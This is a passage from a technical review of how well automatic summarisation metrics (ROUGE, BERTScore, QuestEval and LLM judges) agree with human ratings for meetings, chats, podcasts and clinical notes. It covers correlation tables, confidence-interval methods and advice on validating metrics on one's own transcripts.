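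ROUGE recall would have been a particularly bad choice. The entry with the highest recall (0.282) was a baseline that copied the first minute of the transcript, and the assessors gave it a score of 0.93.

*Current Challenges and Future Directions in Podcast Information Access* (2021) predicts that podcasts will worsen the known problems of word matching because they span so many genres and their summaries have so many uses. The TREC episodes included sleep aids and avant-garde performances, which don't have a topic in the usual sense. Neither the track nor Manakul and Gales tested BERTScore, so these results don't show whether its softer matching would have helped.

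### How long a doctor needs to correct a note

In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) timed doctors as they corrected notes from medical consultations, which is a more concrete measure than a rating. The study used 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. A speech recogniser transcribed them, with errors such as "stole" for "stool", and ten versions of BART wrote the part of the note that records the patient's history.

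Five general practitioners listened to every recording and took their own notes. For each consultation, they then corrected four machine-written notes and one written by the consulting doctor, without knowing that a human had written any of them. They also listed the incorrect statements and omissions in each note. Correcting a machine-written note took 136 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for a doctor's note.

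This gave three possible references: the consulting doctor's note, the evaluator's own notes, and the corrected version of the candidate. The table gives Spearman correlations, signed so that a positive number means better scores went with less editing or fewer errors. The last two columns use the average score over all three references. Levenshtein distance is the minimum number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

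| Metric | Editing time, doctor's note | Editing time, evaluator's notes | Editing time, corrected candidate | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

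The first column is closest to ordinary use, where the only reference is a note by the doctor who saw the patient. As a benchmark, Moramarco and colleagues calculated that the number of sentences in a note correlated with editing time at 0.41, which is lower than the correlation for BERTScore but at least as high as the one for ROUGE. The figures in this column may be too high because the doctor's note was also one of the five candidates. If the calculation included that note, it matched itself perfectly and also took little time to correct, which would raise the correlation.

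The values in the third column are much higher because the comparison is circular. A corrected candidate differs from the original only by the evaluator's edits, so any measure of difference will tend to reflect the amount of editing. This also explains some of Levenshtein distance's success and inflates the last two columns, because their averages include the corrected candidate.

ROUGE-L precision correlated more strongly with incorrect statements (0.61) than with omissions (0.31), while recall correlated more strongly with omissions (0.66) than with incorrect statements (0.37). This makes sense, since an invented sentence adds words that don't match the reference, and a missing fact leaves words in the reference unmatched. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, although a false statement and an omission may have quite different consequences for a patient.

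The doctors' notes weren't a perfect standard either. Evaluators found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per note. One doctor recorded that the patient's wife and children had also been vomiting, when the patient had mentioned only one child. In another case, the evaluators marked statements as incorrect that the lead clinician considered reasonable medical inferences. Agreement among the five evaluators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, so some of the mismatch between the metrics and the doctors' judgments arises because the doctors disagreed with each other.

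### Counting the facts in a note

In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023), Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues had annotators with medical training list the individual facts in each candidate note and its reference. Factual recall is the share of the reference's facts that the candidate gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the candidate's facts that have no basis in the source.

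Two of the datasets below come from doctor-patient conversations. The third, MEDIQA-RRS, consists of summaries of written radiology reports, which makes it a useful comparison. Each cell gives the metric's Pearson correlation with factual recall, which should be positive, then with the hallucination rate, which should be negative.

| Metric | MTS-Dialog: conversation, 36-word references | MEDIQA-RRS: written reports, 28-word references | Consult-Facts: conversation, 214-word references |
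|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 precision | −0.09 / −0.16 | −0.10 / −0.39 | 0.32 / −0.73 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.57 / 0.02 | 0.55 / −0.22 | 0.80 / −0.39 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.39 / −0.08 | 0.39 / −0.31 | 0.70 / −0.55 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.11 / −0.18 | −0.07 / −0.30 | 0.47 / −0.56 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.62 / 0.02 | 0.56 / −0.21 | 0.80 / −0.37 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.32 / −0.30 | 0.69 / −0.49 |

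On the two datasets with short references, the metrics reflected factual recall almost equally well for conversations and radiology reports. ROUGE-1 F1 correlated with factual recall at 0.39 on both, and BERTScore did slightly better on the conversations. As a measure of hallucinations, F1 was nearly useless on the conversations and weakly useful on the radiology reports. The datasets differ in more than whether the source is a conversation, so this isn't a clean test, but it doesn't support the idea that conversation in itself stops the metrics from measuring coverage.

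Consult-Facts has the highest correlations in the table, but there is reason to discount them. Ben Abacha and colleagues explain that summarisation models drafted the reference notes and people then finalised them. This can favour machine wording, as in Hanna and Bojar's translation tests. The set also has only 54 notes.

The way people count errors matters even more. Consult-Facts is a random sample from a larger collection. In that collection, annotators went section by section, highlighting wrong phrases and marking where something was missing. On 3,397 sections about the history of the patient's illness, ROUGE-1's F1 correlated at −0.24 with hallucinations and −0.22 with omissions, and BERTScore's F1 at −0.24 and −0.20. On Consult-Facts, both had correlated at −0.79 with omissions.

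The same summariser produced the candidates in both cases. The correlations may differ because listing facts makes annotators compare the candidate with the reference point by point, much as the metrics compare words. Splitting the notes into sections may also have lowered the correlations. Either way, a figure such as −0.79 depends heavily on the annotation method.

In this study, Ben Abacha and colleagues also tested the effect of truncation directly, which is rare. In the full collection, 31% of the summaries exceeded BERTScore's limit of 512 tokens. The researchers ran a version of BERTScore that gives medical terms double weight, with and without overlapping windows that cover the whole text. The correlations with hallucinations and omissions changed by at most 0.01. However, most of the texts lost little or nothing to truncation, since the longest type of section averages 333 words,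 or roughly 430 tokens, and the researchers report results only for the precision version.

### Notes by newer models

These two studies tested only summaries from models trained for summarisation. General-purpose language models write in their own style, which creates a problem similar to the one with copied chat lines. *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT in medical dialogue summarization* (2024) compared ChatGPT with BART. BART's best scores were 15% higher than ChatGPT's on ROUGE-1, 53% higher on ROUGE-2 and 7% higher on BERTScore, but medical experts preferred ChatGPT. BART's summaries did well on readability, but fewer than 30% passed on any other criterion.

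Like the models trained on QMSum, BART may have scored higher on both metrics because it had learned the references' style. The gap in BERTScore may look smaller only because raw BERTScores vary so little.

Metrics can rank systems much better when all the candidates come from general-purpose models. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, from 2026, experts rated summaries by six recent open models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The correlation with relevance over the six models, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.93 for ROUGE-1 and above 0.99 for BERTScore. The paper concludes that automatic metrics are poorly suited to the task, partly because a summary shares few n-grams with a much longer source, but a metric can give low scores and still rank systems correctly.

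That result has major limitations. It covers only six systems, the sources were written patient records rather than conversations, and the metrics compared each summary with its source because there were no references. Still, it suggests that the models' age isn't why the metrics fail in the ChatGPT study.

Researchers working on clinical notes now rely less on ROUGE and BERTScore but still use them. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, had 20 clinicians rate outputs from two of its benchmarks. It keeps both metrics only as secondary measures because of their limited agreement with clinical judgment. *MedSynth* (2025) moves ROUGE to an appendix and relies mainly on a panel of LLM judges, which three medical professionals helped to check. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, a 2026 study of 72 consultations, still reports ROUGE-L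 and BERTScore but adds human assessment of correctness, completeness, conciseness, fluency and attention to the patient's concerns.

Another approach is to average many metrics. *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) scores recent models' notes on 326 consultations with the plain average of seven metrics, to reduce the influence of any single one. Five of the seven, including three versions of ROUGE, count shared words or characters, so the average still largely measures overlap. If all seven penalise an unfamiliar style, averaging won't remove the penalty. The study also uses two LLM judges that see the conversation.

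Newer studies increasingly check specific facts. In *ASCRIBE* (2026), which deals with consultation notes in Thai, a language model judges whether the note fully supports each fact in a reference list. The score is the share of facts that are fully supported. A second version counts only facts that could affect diagnosis or treatment, or that the note must contain. ROUGE has no comparable way to penalize a missing drug allergy more than missing small talk.

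*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) studies what happens when AI-written notes overstate a diagnosis and another model then summarises them. It reports ROUGE-L and BERTScore for general similarity, but uses a separate evaluator to label the diagnosis in each summary as confirmed, still possible or absent. Turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" removes only one word from a note, so it would barely change either metric.

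Checks like these also require deciding what counts as an error. According to *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), clinicians readily accept paraphrase and medical inference in a note, while LLM judges with strict instructions may mark the same statements as unsupported. Moramarco and colleagues' evaluators had the same disagreement with their lead clinician.

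## How much weight the published correlations can bear

Many of the correlations for meetings, chats and consultations come from fewer than 200 summaries, often written by a few systems. Another sample of similar summaries would have given different correlations. A 95% confidence interval indicates how much they might vary. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true correlation.

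### The Fisher transformation

A correlation can't go above 1 or below −1, so the likely error around a high value is lopsided. The Fisher transformation stretches the ends of the scale, which makes the error roughly symmetrical:

$$z = \operatorname{arctanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The interval comes from adding and subtracting a margin on the stretched scale and then converting back:

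$$\tanh\left(z \pm 1.96\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{n-b}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of summaries or, for a system-level correlation, the number of systems. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives the constants *b* and *c*. For Pearson's coefficient, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1; for Spearman's, *b* = 3 and *c* = √(1 + *r*²/2); and for Kendall's, *b* = 4 and *c* = √0.437.

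Liu and Liu found a Spearman correlation of 0.08 between ROUGE-SU4 and the average rating of 24 system summaries of meetings. On the stretched scale the correlation is still 0.08, with a margin of 0.43. Converting back gives an interval from −0.33 to 0.47. The table gives intervals for other results, calculated the same way.

| Result | Correlation | *n* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, ROUGE-SU4 | 0.08 | 24 | −0.33 to 0.47 |
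| Meetings, ROUGE-SU4 with speaker labels | 0.14 | 24 | −0.28 to 0.52 |
| News in the SAMSum study, ROUGE-1 | 0.47 | 100 | 0.30 to 0.61 |
| Chats in the SAMSum study, ROUGE-1 | 0.32 | 150 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| AutoMin 2023, ranking of systems by ROUGE-1 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.15 to 0.93 |
| AutoMin 2023, ranking of systems by BERTScore | 0.14 | 7 | −0.54 to 0.71 |

(The AutoMin figures are Kendall correlations, calculated from the 18 and 12 pairs of systems, out of 21, that the metrics put in the annotators' order.)

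Overlapping confidence intervals don't prove that two correlations are equal, especially when both come from the same summaries and ratings, as in the speaker-label comparison, because sampling error then affects both in much the same way. When both correlations are small, the standard error of their difference on the stretched scale is about √(2(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 3)), where *s* is the correlation between the two versions of the metric. If *s* were 0.9, the standard error would be 0.10, which is larger than the observed gain of 0.06. The two versions would have to correlate above 0.99 for the gain to be statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

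The news and chat results come from separate summaries, so the test is simpler. The difference on the stretched scale is 0.510 − 0.332 = 0.178, and its standard error is √(1/97 + 1/147) = 0.131. The difference is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. If there were no real difference between news and chats, a gap at least this large would appear in about one study in six (p ≈ 0.17). A study would need roughly 500 summaries of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

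### Summaries that share a meeting or a system

The formula treats every summary as a separate piece of evidence, but Liu and Liu's 24 summaries came from only six meetings. If one meeting was unusually hard to summarise, it affected four of them at once. A rough correction replaces *n* with an effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)d}$$

Here *k* is the number of summaries per source, and *d* measures how similarly summaries of the same source affect the correlation, from 0 (no more similarly than summaries of different sources) to 1 (identically). For these meetings, the effective number is between 6 and 24. At 6, the interval around 0.08 would run from −0.78 to 0.84.

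Because the summaries also share systems, Deutsch and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both the sources and the systems at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the many results forms the interval. Unlike the Fisher formula, this method doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, an assumption that was generally false for their data.

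They tested the methods on three sets of news summaries. Each time, they split the systems and sources into two halves, calculated a 95% confidence interval for the correlation from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation from the other. With a good method, it should do so about 95% of the time.

| Method | Success, system level | Success, summary level |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 72–87% | 100% |
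| Bootstrap, sources only | 58–70% | 62–73% |
| Bootstrap, systems only | 76–81% | 72–73% |
| Bootstrap, both | 82–98% | 88–93% |

Fisher intervals are too narrow at the system level, so the AutoMin intervals above probably understate the uncertainty. At the summary level, Fisher intervals are too wide to be useful. Resampling only the source articles did worst at the system level, which suggests that the choice of systems matters more there than the choice of articles.

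This method gives wide intervals even for large studies. For 16 systems and 100 news articles, the interval for ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall correlation ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 could therefore have ranked between 9% and 54% of system pairs wrongly.

### Eighty correlations at once

Testing many correlations is also a problem, because some will look significant by chance. In their first study of QMSum, Kirstein and colleagues correlated ten metrics with eight types of error, for 80 tests in total. Ten correlations were significant at the usual 5% threshold, but about four would be expected to be significant even if no metric were related to any error.

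Ten significant correlations are more than chance alone would suggest, but they aren't independent. Six concern structural disorganisation, and four of those are for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which all count matching words. If disorganised summaries happened to share fewer words with their references in this sample, all four correlations would reach significance together. A fifth is for LENS, which gave disorganised summaries higher scores.

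The strict Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 35 summaries and 80 tests, a correlation would have to reach about 0.54 in either direction to pass, and the strongest was −0.46. The correction is stricter than necessary when the metrics resemble each other, but it still suggests that each of these results needs further testing. The largest of 80 estimates also tend to be exaggerated, because chance helped make them large. This may partly explain why ROUGE-1's correlation with missing information fell from −0.40 to nearly zero in the later, larger study.

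### Disagreement between raters sets a ceiling

No metric can agree perfectly with ratings that are partly noise. If *a* is the agreement between single raters, the reliability of the average of *q* raters is approximately

$$\rho = \frac{qa}{1+(q-1)a}$$

and the highest correlation that a metric can be expected to reach is about √*ρ*. The formulas strictly need a measure of reliability, so using kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for *a* gives only a rough ceiling. The table does this for Gliwa and colleagues, who averaged two linguists' ratings, and for *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, which collected three ratings per summary.

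| Ratings | Agreement | Ceiling for individual summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gliwa and colleagues, news | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Gliwa and colleagues, chats | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, news, judged against the article | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, checked fact by fact against the reference | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Rater noise puts a ceiling of 0.74 on the correlation for news, so 0.47 is better than it looks. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.64 for news and 0.39 for chats, which widens the gap between them. The margins of error grow too, so the gap is no more statistically significant than before. The true ceilings are somewhat lower, because Gliwa and colleagues excluded from the calculation any summary that one linguist rated 1 and the other −1.

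The ceiling matters less at the system level, where averaging over many summaries removes most of the noise. But averaging can't remove a preference that the raters share. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, the same pool of workers judged 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles in four ways. The table gives the system-level Kendall correlations with the F1 versions of the metrics.

| What the raters judged | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
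|---|---|---|
| How good the summary seems, without seeing the article | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| How well it captures the article's key points | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| How similar its content is to the reference | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| How many of the reference's facts it contains, adjusted for length | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Every row used the same summaries and metrics, so whether ROUGE-1 looks excellent or useless here depends entirely on what the raters were asked.

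The ratings in the second row aren't clearly the better standard, though. They had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with ratings from people who hadn't seen the article, and 0.88 with summary length. The raters may have rewarded long summaries that read well, with little regard for the article. Raters have even more reason to skip the source when it is a two-hour meeting.

Correlations are harder to compare between studies when raters judged summaries against different texts. Summaries of long papers in Koh and colleagues' study were rated against references, while the AutoMin minutes were rated against transcripts. If the correlations differ, the cause could be what raters were asked to judge as easily as the use of spoken input.

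### One reference, or a poor one

When a document has only one reference, a metric's score depends partly on who wrote that reference. *References Matter* measured how much this affects rankings by picking references at random, ranking the systems by their scores, and repeating this 100 times. With one reference per document, the ROUGE rankings correlated only weakly to moderately with each other on two of the three datasets, and some pairs correlated negatively. BERTScore's rankings were more stable on news articles but not on the dataset with 12 genres, which had only four systems to rank.

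A metric whose scores change with the choice of reference summary can't consistently match human judgements. The human summarisers of the meetings Liu and Liu studied often chose different utterances, so another reference could easily have changed the scores.

Adding references may not solve the problem. In *References Matter*, more references raised the correlation with human ratings for older news summarisers, but made no difference or lowered it slightly for recent language models. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Text Summarization* that ROUGE's correlations with ratings of news summaries were slightly lower with five or ten references than with one.

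### Systems of similar quality

A correlation also depends on how much the systems differ. Almost any metric will score a good summariser above one that produces nonsense, and each easy pair like this raises the system-level correlation. Researchers mostly use metrics to compare a new system with a slightly older one, which is harder. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) surveyed 23 papers from 2020 and 2021 and found an average gap of 0.49 ROUGE-1 points between the two best systems.

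"Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics" tests how well ROUGE ranks systems with similar scores. It uses two collections of human-rated news summaries, one from 16 systems and the other from 25. It scores every system on the full test set of 11,490 articles and compares the scores with human ratings for 100 articles, calculating Kendall's correlation only from pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differ by less than a set amount.

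| Pairs included | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-1 gap below 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

For score differences between systems of the size that papers usually report, ROUGE-1 predicted the human ranking barely better than chance. BERTScore also did worse on close pairs, and its correlation with human judgments across the 16 systems fell from 0.77 to 0.42 when only the closest fifth of pairs was included.

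These estimates are uncertain. A fifth of the pairs among 16 systems is 24 pairs, and a correlation of 0.08 corresponds to ordering 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly. Ratings of 100 articles may also be too noisy to show which of two similar systems is better, in which case even a perfect metric would seem to fail. Deutsch and colleagues raise both points and call the figures their best estimates.

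A larger test had similar results. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* used 500 news articles and grouped 66 pairs of systems by how far apart their human scores were. ROUGE-1 recall ordered about six of the 11 closest pairs correctly, nine of the next 11, and all of the remaining 44.

The effect of the spread has a simple formula. Suppose a metric's scores rise in a straight line with quality, with constant scatter around the line, and the correlation is *r*. For a group of systems whose quality varies only *u* times as much, the correlation becomes

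$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If a metric has a correlation of 0.9 with human ratings across all systems, the correlation drops to 0.46 in a group where the standard deviation of quality is a quarter as large, even though the metric is just as precise. This may have happened with podcasts, where ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.91 over all 19 systems but showed no agreement with people on the best seven.

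### Is news really easier to score?

Correlation with human ratings depends partly on how much the systems differ in quality, which weakens the contrast between news and speech. Lin's correlations of up to 0.99 came from early news systems that may have differed greatly in quality. If the systems in a meeting study are closer together, the correlation will be lower even if ROUGE works equally well on speech. To show that speech causes the lower correlation, a study would need news and meeting systems with similar spreads of quality, the same question for raters and references of similar standard.

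News can also produce very low correlations. Kryściński and colleagues had five people rate each summary that 13 systems produced for 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. With one reference, ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation was 0.07 with relevance and 0.08 with factual consistency, lower than most of the figures for chats and consultations. The sample was large enough to rule out a much higher correlation with relevance. With 1,300 summaries, the 95% confidence interval around 0.07 is about 0.02 to 0.12, or somewhat wider after allowing for summaries that share an article or a system.

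The similarity of the systems is a more likely explanation, since all 13 had average ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.6. The task was also vague. When five people summarised the same article and marked the sentences they had relied on, at least three of them agreed on an average of 0.6 sentences per article, out of about 17. This rose to 1.4 when their summaries had to answer three set questions. Low agreement about what matters in a meeting may therefore have nothing to do with speech, because people also disagree about what matters in a short news article.

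*Revisiting the Gold Standard* offers the fairest comparison of news and chats because it used one method for both. It split each reference into single facts, and workers checked which of those facts each summary contained. Each dataset had 500 sources and summaries from 8 to 12 systems, all pretrained models. The table gives Kendall correlations for the recall versions of the metrics, first at the system level and then at the summary level.

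| Metric | News, CNN and Daily Mail | News, one-sentence BBC summaries | Chats, SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.79 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 0.64 / 0.27 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 / 0.45 | 0.57 / 0.28 | 0.86 / 0.42 |

At the summary level, correlations for chats fall between those for the two news datasets, much closer to the higher ones for CNN and Daily Mail articles. At the system level, chats have the highest correlations for all three metrics, though with only eight systems. The result doesn't extend to false statements, because it comes from checking the reference's facts, a task that suits these metrics. It doesn't extend to long recordings either, because the chats are short and typed. But it is stronger evidence than the gap between 0.47 and 0.32 in the SAMSum study, and it gives little sign that chats are harder to score than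 news.

### Testing a metric on one's own transcripts

Published correlations transfer poorly, so a team that plans to rely on ROUGE or BERTScore for its own meetings or consultations should test the metric on a sample of them.

The ratings should match the decision that the scores will support. If the aim is to catch omissions, raters can list the important facts in a transcript and check which ones each summary contains. They should count false statements separately. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* recommends judging reference-based metrics against the reference, because this separates the metric's faults from the reference's. But when a team uses such a metric, the quality of the reference also affects the scores, so the main test should use ratings made against the transcript. If the correlation is low, a second round of ratings against the reference can show whether the problem lies in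 the metric or the reference.

At least two people should rate some of the same summaries, so that the team can estimate the highest correlation a metric could reach with human ratings. Having someone rate a few summaries without the transcript would also help. If those ratings closely match the ones made with it, the raters may be judging style or length.

The candidates should come from systems the team might use. Adding a very weak system, or the reference itself, makes the metric look better than it is. The sources should be a random sample of the team's recordings, including long and badly transcribed ones. The team should decide in advance which version of the metric to test, because trying ten versions and reporting the best repeats the problem of the 80 correlations.

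The Fisher transformation gives the number of summaries needed. For an interval from about 0.2 to 0.4 around a correlation of 0.3, the margin on the stretched scale is (0.424 − 0.203)/2 = 0.110, so

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96}{0.110}\right)^2 \approx 320$$

This assumes one summary per source. Rating several summaries of each meeting saves reading time, but each extra summary adds less information. The table shows the trade-off for an assumed *d* of 0.2.

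| Summaries per meeting | Meetings | Summaries in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 320 |
| 4 | 128 | 510 |
| 10 | 89 | 890 |

Once the ratings are in, the team can estimate *d*'s effect directly by bootstrapping whole meetings, keeping all the summaries of a meeting together.

These numbers apply to judging individual summaries. A system-level correlation is meaningless for choosing between two or three systems. It is better to compare their human ratings directly, although that takes more ratings than most studies collect. In the power analysis from *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, 100 news articles gave only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference between systems 1 to 2 ROUGE-1 points apart, and 500 articles gave about a 50% chance.

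Even a smaller test, with 80 summaries from separate meetings, can rule out some claims. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 would run from about 0.1 to 0.5, which is too wide to choose between two similar metrics but excludes a correlation of 0.7 with human judgments.

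## Whether metrics that read the transcript do better

A metric that reads the chat between Ola and Kurt has the information to determine who should call whom, and it doesn't depend on what one person chose to put in a reference summary. But it has to find the right evidence in the source and interpret it correctly, and both are harder when the source is a conversation.

### Comparing answers to questions

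Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, proposed turning both texts into questions and checking whether their answers agree. The metric works as follows:

1. Treat every name and noun in the summary as an answer, and have a language model write a question for each. Drop any question that a second model can't answer correctly from the summary itself.
2. Have the second model answer the remaining questions from the source. Score each answer from 0 to 1 by the words it shares with the summary's answer. The average is precision.
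3. Generate questions from the source in the same way, and estimate how likely it is that the summary contains an answer to each. A third model, trained on news articles and their human summaries, gives more weight to questions that a human summary would probably answer. The weighted average is recall.
4. Combine precision and recall into F1, as in ROUGE.

Write *Q*(*x*) for the questions *q* and answers *a* generated from text *x*, *A*(*s*,*q*) for the answer found in the source *s*, *w<sub>q</sub>* for a question's weight and *u*(*c*,*q*) for the probability that the candidate *c* has no answer. Then

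$$P = \frac{1}{|Q(c)|}\sum_{(q,a)\in Q(c)} F_1\big(A(s,q),a\big), \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{q\in Q(s)} w_q\,\big(1-u(c,q)\big)}{\sum_{q\in Q(s)} w_q}$$

The first model might turn the false sentence "Kurt will call her" into the question "Who will call Ola?", with the answer "Kurt". Nobody in the chat offers to call Ola, so a good second model would find no answer there and precision would fall. But the second model would have to resolve "me" in "call me" to Kurt, and Scialom and colleagues trained it on encyclopedia and news text. Recall is less strict because it gives a summary credit for any answer, even a wrong one.

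On news summaries by 16 systems, QuestEval had a summary-level Pearson correlation of 0.42 with ratings of factual consistency and 0.39 with ratings of relevance. With one reference summary, the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.19 for ROUGE-1, and 0.09 and 0.18 for BERTScore. With eleven references, ROUGE-1's correlation with relevance rose to 0.36, but its correlation with consistency rose only to 0.18. Extra references can therefore make ROUGE nearly as good as QuestEval at measuring coverage, but they don't make up for its lack of fact-checking.

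This advantage may not carry over to meetings. Kirstein and colleagues note that QuestEval tends to favour meeting summaries with missing information. Its weights come from news, where editors judge importance differently. A 9,000-word transcript also contains far more nouns to ask about than an article.

### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge needs only a prompt. The prompt Nguyen and colleagues published contains the source, the summary and short definitions of clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The model rates the summary from 1 to 5 on each, with a sentence or two of explanation.

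In *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, Kirstein and colleagues divide the task into smaller ones. Their judge, MESA, uses GPT-4o and goes through three steps for each of eight types of error:

1. The prompt contains a definition of the error, the summary and the transcript. The model lists passages of the summary that might contain the error, with reasons.
2. The model checks this list against the transcript, decides which passages really are errors and rates how severe each one is.
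3. The model rates the effect of this type of error on the whole summary, from 0 (none) to 5, and states how confident it is.

In a version that uses more computation, one copy of the model drafts an answer at each step, three others challenge it, and a moderator combines the results.

If *e<sub>n</sub>* is the rating for error type *n*, *k<sub>n</sub>* the model's confidence and *i<sub>n</sub>* a fixed weight, the overall impact and the final score out of 10 are

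$$I = \frac{\sum_n e_n k_n i_n}{\sum_n k_n i_n}, \qquad \text{quality} = 10 - 1.8\,I$$

The weight is 1.1 for omissions, hallucinations and irrelevant content, 0.9 for repetition, incoherence and poor language, and 1 for the other two. These weights are so close together that one grave error barely lowers the quality score. If a summary gets the worst possible rating for hallucination and 0 for everything else, with equal confidence in every rating, *I* is 5.5/8 = 0.69 and the quality score is still 8.8. The separate ratings are more useful to a team worried about invented decisions.

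### The same meeting summaries, scored both ways

Kirstein and colleagues tested MESA on the same 170 QMSum summaries on which ROUGE and BERTScore had reflected errors poorly. They also tested G-Eval, an older LLM judge, using GPT-4 and giving it the same eight criteria and the transcript. The table shows how each score correlates with the presence of an error. Negative values are better because they mean that scores tend to be lower when an error is present. "With feedback" means that a model had compared MESA's ratings with human ones and added advice to the prompts.

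| Error | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | G-Eval | MESA | MESA with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Redundancy | 0.13 | −0.04 | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.69 |
| Wrong references | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Hallucination | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.26 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Incoherence | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.63 |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | 0.02 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.52 |
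| Structural disorganisation | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.35 | −0.43 |
| Irrelevance | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.21 |

Both judges did better than ROUGE-1 and BERTScore on most types of error, including wrong references, which neither older metric detected. BERTScore was still best at reflecting irrelevant content. The judges' weakest results include those for hallucinations and omissions, which probably matter most to someone who missed the meeting.

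The last column probably overstates MESA's performance, because the feedback came from human ratings and the main text mentions no separate set of summaries for testing. MESA also rates each type of error separately, whereas ROUGE gives one score for all eight types. Before feedback, the version of MESA with several copies rated every type of error more severely than people did, by 0.9 to 3.2 points on the five-point scale.

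Other comparisons favour the older metrics. On the AutoMin minutes, GPT-4's scores agreed less well with adequacy ratings than ROUGE-1 did. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (2025) reports a similar result, apparently for SAMSum chats. ROUGE-1 correlated with human faithfulness ratings at 0.40, BERTScore at 0.27 and an LLM's rating at 0.23. So reading the source doesn't guarantee better agreement with human ratings, even for short chats that fit easily into the prompt.

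### Near-perfect scores for meetings

Judges fail on meetings partly because they can score summaries far too high. In *Comparison-Based Automatic Evaluation for Meeting Summarization*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2025) had GPT models summarise QMSum meetings. A judge then listed up to 16 key facts and checked what share of them each summary contained. The table shows this share for each source of key facts.

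| Summariser | Facts from a human summary, GPT-4o as judge | Facts from the transcript, GPT-4o as judge | Facts from the transcript, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 58% | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 99% | 100% |

When the judge chose the facts from the transcript, almost every summary looked complete. This is probably because similar models pick out similar things as important, so the judge rarely checks for anything the summariser left out. A human reference adds a different view of what mattered, though only one person's.

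Gong and colleagues treat the first column as the human standard, and also conclude that GPT-4o favours its own summaries. The table is weak evidence for that, because GPT-4o's summaries lead by 20 points when the facts come from human summaries and by only 9 when GPT-4o picks them from the transcript. But GPT-4o did the checking in both columns, so a bias could have affected both.

Their alternative, CREAM, compares two summaries at a time against facts extracted from the pair, then ranks the systems with the Elo formula from chess. They report that this raised the rank correlation with the standard from 0.5 to 1. With only three systems, that increase comes from correcting the order of one neighbouring pair, and in the first column GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are less than 2 points apart. CREAM also doesn't use the transcript, so it can't detect an omission that both summaries share.

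Gong and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores for factual errors had a correlation of 0.38 with human judgments on a news dataset, but only 0.11 on internal Zoom meetings. They didn't test ROUGE or BERTScore, so the study doesn't show whether these older metrics do better on meetings.

### Mistaking one speaker for another

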